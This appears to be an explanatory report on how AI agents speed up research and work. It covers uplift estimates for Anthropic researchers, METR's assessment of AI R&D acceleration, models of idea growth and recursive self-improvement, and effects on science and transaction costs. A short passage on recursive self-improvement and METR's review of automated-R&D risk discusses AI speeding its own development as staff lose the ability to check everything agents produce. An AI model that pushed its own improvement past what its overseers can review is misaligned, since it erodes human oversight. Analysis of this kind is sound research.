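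A researcher's output depends on code and on everything else the job involves, such as thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. Kwa starts with a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

Y = C^β × R^(1−β)

Here *Y* is the value of the research, *C* is the amount of code, *R* is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If code output grows by a factor *M* and other work stays the same, the uplift *U* is

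U = M^β

With half of research time spent on code, β is 0.5 and the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. For Cobb–Douglas it is 1. If code and other work go together like left and right shoes, the elasticity is zero, and extra code is useless without more of everything else. With a high elasticity, code can largely replace other work. Nobody knows the true value for AI research, so one might expect it to ruin the estimate. Kwa shows that it hardly matters, because the observed output of code already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time:

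M = g × (share of time on code now ÷ share before)

where *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. The table gives the combinations that produce eight times as much code, assuming that researchers divide their time sensibly.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on code | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
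| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers soon have all the code they can use, so they cut coding to a sixth of their time. For code output to rise eightfold anyway, coding must have become 23 times faster. The researchers gain mainly from having two thirds more time for everything else. At an elasticity of 2, code can stand in for other work, so researchers spend much more time on it, and an eightfold rise means that coding became only about five times faster. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases because the larger speed-up produces code that soon loses its value, while the smaller one produces code that keeps it.

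The close match is partly luck. The elasticity has almost no effect on the result when *M* is near e² (about 7.4), and Anthropic's figure is 8. The share of time spent on code matters far more. The Cobb–Douglas formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30% before AI and 4.3 if it was 70%. Kwa chose one half because the people he asked found it reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure about it.

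One of several objections he takes seriously is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much real code, and the square root of that gives an uplift of about 2.1. The result becomes somewhat more sensitive to the elasticity, since 4.4 is further from e² than 8 is. Elasticities from 0.5 to 2 give uplifts from about 2.2 down to 2.0.

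AI may also speed up important code much less than routine code. When the model includes this difference, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Adding the correction for wordiness lowers it further, to between 1.8 and 2.1.

Some of the new code may have little value. At METR, Kwa has seen people redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check, or build a tool to display how a project's tasks depend on one another. The model partly accounts for this, because it assumes that each extra piece of code is worth less than the last. But it also assumes that researchers stop coding when something else would be a better use of their time. They may not, because programming with agents can be fun, and a company that publishes charts of its code output gives its staff a reason to produce more.

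This last objection seems the most serious, because the whole method relies on inferring the value of code from people's willingness to spend time on it. The estimate could also be too low, because Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other half of the job even 1.3 times more productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. His overall guess for the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

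Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 of them was that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times for the same period. By October, employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double the figure they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model.

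The twelvefold figure, reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because one person's gain isn't the same as the company's, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. METR itself estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. In May, METR (2026) made similar complaints about an earlier staff survey, which had few respondents and coarse answer options.

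By Kwa's formula, if code were half the job and AI helped with nothing else, a twelvefold uplift would take 144 times as much code. The newer model probably helps with much more than code, so the employees could be partly right, but AI would have to speed up nearly everything they do. More likely, many of them compared how long their current tasks take with AI to how long they would take by hand, including tasks they would never have done by hand.

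### Very small firms

If agents can do the work of employees, very small firms should be able to do what large ones did. Crawford expects many businesses to appear in markets too small to support a human team. Founders would need less money to start a business because agents would do work they now have to hire people for. The study of Anthropic's workforce raises the possibility of one-person start-ups with billions in revenue.

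US business applications rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to about 5.5 million in 2023, according to the Census Bureau's Business Formation Statistics, which track applications for an employer's tax number. Most of that rise came in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic and before the release of ChatGPT, so it had causes other than agents. An application is also a weak sign of a working business. The Bureau classes only about a third of applications as likely to lead to a firm with employees. Agents may lower this share further if founders manage without staff, which would make the official numbers harder to interpret.

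More founders are also working alone. Carta, which manages share ownership for start-ups, reported in its *Solo Founders Report* (2025) that about 36% of new US start-ups on its platform had a single founder in the first half of 2025, up from about 24% in 2019. This rise, too, began before agents were of much use. Solo founders can also hire people later, so the figures don't show how large their firms become.

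It will take years to learn whether such firms last. About a fifth of new US businesses close within a year and about half within five, a pattern long seen in Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. A firm founded in 2026 around that year's agents can't have a five-year record until 2031. Agents could raise the survival rate by reducing the money a firm needs each month. They could also lower it, because competitors can quickly copy a product that one person can build in a weekend.

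A trial in Kenya suggests that help from AI doesn't automatically make a business more successful. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Nicholas Otis and colleagues, 2023) describes how randomly selected small-business owners were given an AI adviser on their phones. On average it made no difference. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The adviser was an early model that could only talk, and an agent that carries out the work may help more. But the owner still has to choose which advice to follow, and the two groups seem to have differed in how they chose.

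The figure enthusiasts quote most often, revenue per employee, is easy to misread. TechRadar reports that Anthropic has hired fewer people per dollar of revenue than earlier large technology companies did. But a firm that buys computing power instead of hiring staff will have higher revenue per employee even if it spends just as much, and the people who build and run the data centres aren't counted because they work for someone else. A one-person firm likewise relies on other companies for payments, delivery and the agents themselves.

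Anthropic's growth is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Few companies have better access to agents or more experience in using them, yet its workforce grew from about 3,000 in late 2025 to more than 3,500 by October 2026, and its technical staff grew too. However, junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of new technical staff between early 2025 and mid-2026. The company evidently still finds it worthwhile to employ thousands of people, partly to avoid the time and expense of finding and bargaining with outsiders. Agents seem to let a small firm attempt more than it used to, but large firms have agents as well.

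### Choosing, checking and paying attention

When agents do most of the work, a person's output depends more on having something worth doing. In *I Have Become a Cognitive Empty Nester*, the software engineer Vivek Haldar writes that projects he had thought were deep and ambitious took him only a weekend, and that he then couldn't come up with ideas of that size every day. He adds that someone could build a hundred products, but customers don't have the time or money for that many. At Anthropic, Clark thinks the value of very experienced people has gone up because they can imagine better projects. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment than before.

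Verification, checking that an agent's work is correct and wanted, takes a growing share of the time that remains. Suppose a task would take a person *t* hours by hand. With an agent, it takes *d* hours to give instructions and *c* hours to check the result, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the person redoes the failures by hand, the average uplift is

U = t / (d + c + (1 − p) × t)

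If a person needs half an hour to give instructions for an eight-hour task and an hour to check the result, an agent that succeeds half the time gives an uplift of only about 1.5, because the person still does half the tasks by hand. At a 90% success rate the uplift is 3.5, and with a perfect agent it is 5.3. At that point the agent's speed hardly matters, and the person can gain more only by instructing or checking faster. Because the uplift is low at a 50% success rate, a 50% time horizon of many hours doesn't translate directly into a large gain.

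People at Anthropic can no longer check everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read it all. Clark describes colleagues who mark how much of a document Claude wrote and how much of it they endorse, so that readers know what they can rely on. Staff also build tools that summarise what the agents do, which saves time but means they have to trust the tools as well.

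Reliable agents make careful checking harder to keep up. A Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia explains that a system may work well for months, and employees learn that their review rarely changes anything. When the system finally fails, the company still expects them to step in and holds them responsible. In the formula above, people under pressure will cut *c* first, because the consequences stay hidden until something goes wrong.

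A person's attention also limits how much they can do with agents. One Anthropic employee compared the day to commanding an army of Claudes that all want attention. By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet Claude spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person, so by Amdahl's law, an infinitely fast model would shorten such a session by only a fifth. Some of this waiting is harmless, since the person may be busy with another agent or asleep. But directing agents is taking more effort, and the share of sessions that staff devoted to setting up and supervising them rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

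Work can also expand to fill the time that agents save. Clark admits that he feels guilty while playing with his toddler because he hasn't given an agent something to do. The average Anthropic employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of that increase comes from the larger workforce, but the increase was 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied this effect for eight months in 2025 at a US technology company with about 200 employees (*AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, 2026). The company offered AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into lunch breaks and evenings, often by sending one last prompt before leaving their desks. Product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers then had to review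 and correct it, extra work that a survey of individual productivity would miss. The study covered one company and had no comparison group, so some of these changes may have had other causes.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a much larger experiment that found the opposite. Eleanor Dillon and colleagues randomly chose which of 7,137 office workers would receive an AI assistant for email, documents and meetings. Those who used it spent less time on email and worked less outside regular hours, while their time in meetings didn't change significantly. Both findings may be right, because the tools did different things. Other people determine how much email a worker has to answer, so an assistant that speeds up email can free time, whereas someone with an agent that can build almost anything always has another possible project to start.

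## How faster research speeds up other change

Research influences the pace of events more than most work does. A chemist who finds a better battery changes what carmakers, electricity companies and armies can do, and others then have to respond to what they do. If an accountant works twice as fast and closes twice as many books, most other people's work goes on as before. The economist Paul Romer explained why in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). Any number of people can use an idea at once, while only one person at a time can use a machine or an hour of labour.

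### The growth of ideas

Economists usually describe progress in research with an equation based on Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

g = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, and *g* is the rate at which it grows. *R* is research effort, which can be measured simply as the number of researchers. The constant α only sets the units.

The exponent λ accounts for the losses from working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find once people have found the easy ones. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate the same number of researchers can achieve.

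Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. With λ set to 1, they estimated β at about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the US economy as a whole. Progress therefore slows unless research effort keeps growing. If effort grows at a steady rate *n*, technology's growth rate settles at λn/β.

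Human research effort can't grow quickly for long, because the world has a limited number of people to train. Agents could remove that limit.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If the progress of the century after 1925 had happened that fast, people would have walked on the moon in 1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

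Their argument starts with the supply of AI researchers, which they measure by the number of human researchers who could do the same work remotely. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends multiply the number of AI workers by 25 each year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

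MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing more than 500 times faster than human effort, a figure that comes from comparing percentage growth rates. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of roughly 80, since AI effort doubles about every 11 weeks and human effort about every 18 years. That is still a huge difference, but it hardly matters until AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires, as much as all human researchers do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this will probably happen within two decades, and could happen well within one.

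They then ask how fast AI effort would grow in the decade after that. In their conservative scenario, training runs can't get any larger and AI doesn't speed up its own development. Each year, efficiency still improves 2.5 times and computing power doubles, so research effort grows fivefold, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (Later in the essay they give ten billion-fold for this scenario, which doesn't fit those rates.) In their aggressive scenario, effort keeps growing 25-fold a year.

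Finally, they use the idea equation to calculate how much research effort would have to grow to produce a century of progress in a decade. It would have to grow at least 600-fold, which means doubling about once a year.

The result is easy to check. Suppose technology has been growing steadily while research effort grew at rate *n*, and effort then starts to grow at a faster rate *m*. After *T* years at the new rate, the world has made as much progress as in *Y* ordinary years:

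Y = (1/(λn)) × ln(1 + (n/m) × (e^(λmT) − 1))

The rates are continuous, so *n* is 0.039 for 4% a year and *m* is 1.61 for a fivefold increase each year. With λ at 1 and *T* at ten years, the exponential is about 9.8 million. Multiplying it by n/m gives about 238,000, whose natural logarithm is 12.4. Dividing that by 0.039 gives 316 years, consistent with the figure of over three hundred that MacAskill and Moorhouse report.

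| Growth of research effort | Total over ten years | Years of progress if λ = 1 | Years of progress if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1.5-fold | 10 | 10 |
| Doubling every year | about 1,000-fold | 104 | 52 |
| Fivefold every year | about 10 million-fold | 316 | 222 |
| 25-fold every year | about 100 trillion-fold | 708 | 596 |

β doesn't appear in the formula. A century's worth of ideas makes the next ones harder to find by the same amount whether it takes a hundred years or ten, and the past growth rate already reflects that difficulty. The losses from working in parallel matter more, but even with λ at 0.5, the conservative scenario brings two centuries of progress.

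The conclusion depends most on an assumption missing from the table, that thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research needs equal parts of both, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, which makes each a poor replacement for the other. Unlimited thinking would then only double the effective research effort. If the number of experiments kept growing at 4% a year, the decade would produce at most roughly 17 years' worth of progress, however many AI researchers there were.

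MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this problem by requiring a 10,000-fold increase in research effort instead of the 1,000-fold increase in their model. A fixed allowance is enough if experiments are merely expensive, but at an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra thinking would be enough.

They also give reasons to expect thinking to achieve more than that. Researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, and get more out of old data. In fields such as materials science and biochemistry, simulations can replace some experiments. The value of the remaining experiments would attract money for more laboratories, and later for robots to run them. They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so it could reach a century's worth even if medicine did not advance.

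The last point is true of average progress, but the effects depend on which fields advance. A century of progress in mathematics and none in medicine would change most people's lives much less than the phrase "a century in a decade" suggests.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI research is the first place to look for such a speed-up, because AI companies have the best agents and do most of their experiments on computers. METR examined one such company, Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the examination took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

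Anthropic showed METR the test scores of unreleased models and data on training compute, efficiency gains, headcount and spending on agents. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests for data.

For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's gain would have taken about two years. The result includes unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7.

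METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast.

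These figures could be too high for several reasons. The index consists of tasks with checkable answers, and models may be improving unusually fast at those. METR may also have credited AI with gains that came from Anthropic's own researchers. And Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, and that other reasonable ways of analysing Anthropic's data gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

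The data can also be read another way. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits quite well with a single jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If so, part of the 1.9-fold rate came from one unusually large advance that may not happen again.

The figures could also be too low. Some of the growth rates METR saw had risen further in recent months, so an average since October 2025 would understate them. Anthropic is also still automating more of its research, and METR has seen cases where the index rose less than the models' real-world effects.

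Outsiders can't easily weigh these possibilities, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of a report about 100 pages long. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop progress within 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it isn't confident in its final view.

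Some acceleration at Anthropic therefore looks likely, and a doubling is a reasonable estimate. How much of it is due to AI is much less certain, because that figure comes from METR's judgment of evidence that hardly anyone else can see.

### Why a laboratory gains less than its researchers

Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had multiplied the output of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.8, before correcting for wordy or unimportant code. A laboratory of such researchers wouldn't make progress 2.8 times as fast, because AI research also requires experiments, and researchers with more ideas to test would still have to wait for the same computers.

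Kwa uses a formula that he attributes to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

S = U^0.55 × K^0.45

*S* is the speed-up of the whole laboratory, *U* is the uplift of its researchers and *K* is the factor by which compute has grown. If compute has not grown (*K* = 1), an uplift of 2.83 gives a speed-up of 1.77. Doubling the laboratory's speed through AI alone would take an uplift of about 3.5.

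The formula also lets us compare Kwa's estimate with METR's. An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 2.6, close to Kwa's overall guess of 2.5. The twelvefold uplift that some Anthropic employees reported in October would make the laboratory almost four times as fast, well outside METR's range. The agreement between Kwa and METR is encouraging but not strong confirmation, because Kwa's figure is for the spring and METR's is for the autumn, and the exponents are rough estimates.

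The laboratory's total progress can speed up much more than AI assistance alone would explain, because compute is growing too. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which on its own multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. He calculates that if compute grew eightfold in two years and AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, AI research would move about five times as fast, with AI assistance accounting for only a factor of two.

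### What pretraining loss adds

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. They then measure its errors on text left out of the training data. This measure is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 0.99, the model assigns a typical probability of 37% to the correct next token, and at 0.76 it assigns 47%.

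In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of the company's models on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which.

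*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

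AI probably caused little of this steep fall. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The pseudonymous author gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of ordinary human research produced results all at once, just as the company had plenty of compute to apply them. If so, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

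The measurement may also be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that the code sample is small and that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, a change for which the figures may not be adjusted. He doubts that these problems explain the whole pattern.

Loss also leaves out the large effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Kaplan (2026) notes the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve.

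The opposite seems to have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but general capability indices didn't break from their trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. For now, the sevenfold figure is good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI has improved quickly, but it doesn't mean AI's abilities are growing seven times as fast.

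### Recursive self-improvement

The idea equation also shows what recursive self-improvement requires. Suppose AI systems did all the research on AI software, while the number of chips stayed the same. Software that is twice as efficient would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort *R* would grow in proportion to the efficiency of the software, *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* in the equation gives

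g = α × A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows, and the acceleration dies out. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of the second case, the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, that generation achieves only a 1.5-fold improvement, and so on. Based on past gains in software efficiency, they consider the two cases about equally likely.

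Research also needs chips, which makes the condition harder to meet. If thinking counts for only 0.55 of research and the amount of compute is fixed, then 0.55 × λ has to exceed β, unless better software also lets experiments run on less compute.

Software alone may also achieve less than past progress suggests. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements work well only in large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. Researchers who credit the whole gain to the design overlook the chips that made it possible, and with a fixed number of chips such gains would be smaller. Davidson thinks this barely weakens the case for rapid self-improvement, because companies probably measure their progress every few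 months, and the scale of training doesn't change much in that time. He wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

No organization yet leaves all its research to AI. Anthropic grades its AI research tasks from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous AI). At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude had reached level 4 on 26% of the measured work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It hadn't reached level 5 in any area. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, but METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

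The share of research still done by humans could shrink quickly or persist. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He reasons that mathematics changed just as suddenly and that deep learning also has a history of simple ideas that people missed for years. He acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Naam is more sceptical and points out that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish reliably grew much more slowly than prominent forecasts had implied.

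In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic's August report that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR treats the danger as closer than Anthropic did at the time, and considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Mathematics and computer science first

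Better AI changes the world outside AI companies only when someone uses it to make a discovery, confirms that the discovery is right, turns it into something useful, and then produces and distributes the result. Agents speed up discovery in nearly every field, but how much they speed up the later steps varies widely, which largely explains why some sciences are moving faster than others.

In mathematics, a computer can confirm a result. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

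On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, and the Lean community certified it the next day. By contrast, Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but reviewers found a serious gap, and the repaired proof appeared only in 1995.

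Automatic checking shortens the wait for each result. It also gives an AI system a reliable signal to learn from, because the system can attempt a problem thousands of times and have each attempt checked. Much of computer science has the same advantage, since a researcher can run a new algorithm and measure its speed within minutes.

The proofs have changed little in daily life. Mathematicians had long published theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and computer scientists had done the same with the Unique Games Conjecture, so many of the consequences had already been worked out. A proof usually affects the rest of the world only after someone builds on it, whereas a new algorithm can reach users within days as a software update. Mathematics is therefore strong evidence that research can speed up, but weaker evidence that change outside research speeds up too.

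### Medicine, materials and robotics

In biology, AI can do a lot before a slow experiment begins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that doing this by experiment would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years. But a protein's structure is only one early piece of information in the search for a drug.

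Testing the drug takes much longer. The industry group BIO estimated in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) that a successful drug took an average of 10.5 years to go from its first human trial to approval, and that only about 8% of drugs that entered trials were approved. If the laboratory work before the trials takes five years, agents that finished it instantly would shorten the process from about 15 years to ten. Some of the remaining time is unavoidable, because nobody can learn in a month whether a drug is safe to take for two years.

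In medicine, AI may do more to increase the number of new treatments than to shorten the time each one takes to develop. If better candidates doubled the share of drugs that pass their trials, patients would get twice as many new drugs from the same number of trials, but no single drug would arrive sooner.

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, has come further than most drugs designed with AI. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a biological target to naming a drug candidate, a process that usually takes several years. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Zuojun Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo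 group. That is promising for such a small trial, but the results came out more than four years after Insilico named the candidate, and a drug normally needs larger trials before approval.

Materials scientists don't have to wait for human trials, but they do have to make the material. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. By then, laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. Chemists still have to work out how to make a crystal that is predicted to be stable, and what it could be used for. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

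Automated laboratories could speed up the making of new materials. Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described one in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), where robots mixed, heated and analysed powders and reportedly made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues disputed this in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials and that the mistaken claims came largely from software misreading the X-ray measurements. The robots sped up the experiments, but the results were doubtful because the laboratory had no reliable automatic way to check them.

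Robotics falls between software and the laboratory sciences. A robot can practise in simulation much faster than in a real room, and once one robot has learned a skill, others of the same design can copy it. But simulations model friction and soft objects slightly inaccurately, and someone has to build the robots. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

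Robots have become more capable since then, at least on narrow tasks. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reports that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. General-purpose language models are less reliable at controlling robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had them operate a simulated humanoid, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

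Better robots would help every other experimental science because they could run experiments around the clock. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine robots building factories that build more robots, so that production no longer depends on the number of human workers. They expect this to start slowly, because people would have to build the first generations and costs fall only as production grows. They compare robots to solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That is a price drop of about 27% with each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same path, halving their price would take just over two doublings of production, each of which would require factories, motors and metal as well as ideas.

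## How agents lower the cost of finding, bargaining and contracting

Someone building a robot factory has to find suppliers of motors and metal, agree on prices, write contracts and check that the goods arrive. Transaction costs are the time and money people spend finding a partner, agreeing on terms and making sure both sides keep them.

The British economist Ronald Coase used the costs of finding, bargaining and contracting to explain why companies exist in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). A publisher could hire a different proofreader for every book, but searching and haggling each time costs more than employing somebody and telling them what to read. Managing employees also has costs, which grow as the company takes on more work. As *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) summarises the argument, a company stops growing when organising one more activity internally costs as much as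 buying it on the market. If agents make the market cheaper to use, people will attempt more deals and the size at which companies stop growing will change.

### Which costs fall

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that transaction costs are often the cost of human labour, because somebody has to learn the prices, negotiate, write the contract and monitor what happens afterwards. They expect agents to do much of this work very cheaply.

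Search and communication are the simplest cases. An agent can read every review of a product, ask fifty sellers for a quote at once and keep watching prices for months.

In bargaining, agents' main advantage is that they have no reason to hurry. In standard economic models, the less patient side gets the worse deal, and people are impatient because their time is scarce. An agent can hold many negotiations at once and let them continue for a long time. Shahidi and colleagues suggest it might start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. Such a deal takes less of a person's time but more days to complete.

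Agents can also keep track of deals after they are made. NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man in Houston who gave Muse, Meta's personal agent, access to his email. Muse found that some shirts he had bought for about $70 were now on sale. When the store refused to match the price, Muse suggested wording for a second request, and he got $54.11 back. He could have done this himself, but he said he never would have thought of it.

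The cost of proving identity could fall or rise. Verified digital credentials would let strangers' agents make deals that are now too small to justify a background check. But agents also make it cheap to invent customers, reviewers and job applicants, so until such credentials are common, people may have to spend more to find out who they are dealing with.

### When a person will delegate

Hardly anyone enjoys watching software compile a list of gas grills. People delegate to get a better decision, or to get a similar or slightly worse one with far less effort. If an agent saves *h* hours that a person values at *w* each, charges a fee *f*, and makes the deal worse by *L* on average, delegating pays when

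w × h > f + L

An agent that charges $50 and saves ten hours worth $25 each is worth using even if it overpays by up to $200. If it bargains better than its user would, *L* is negative and the user gains more than $200.

*L* depends largely on how many things the user cares about. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain to an agent. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and many other things. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economist Annie Liang in which imperfect AI copies of people search for partners on their behalf. When enough traits matter, a person does better by meeting two candidates than by letting the copy search through an unlimited number.

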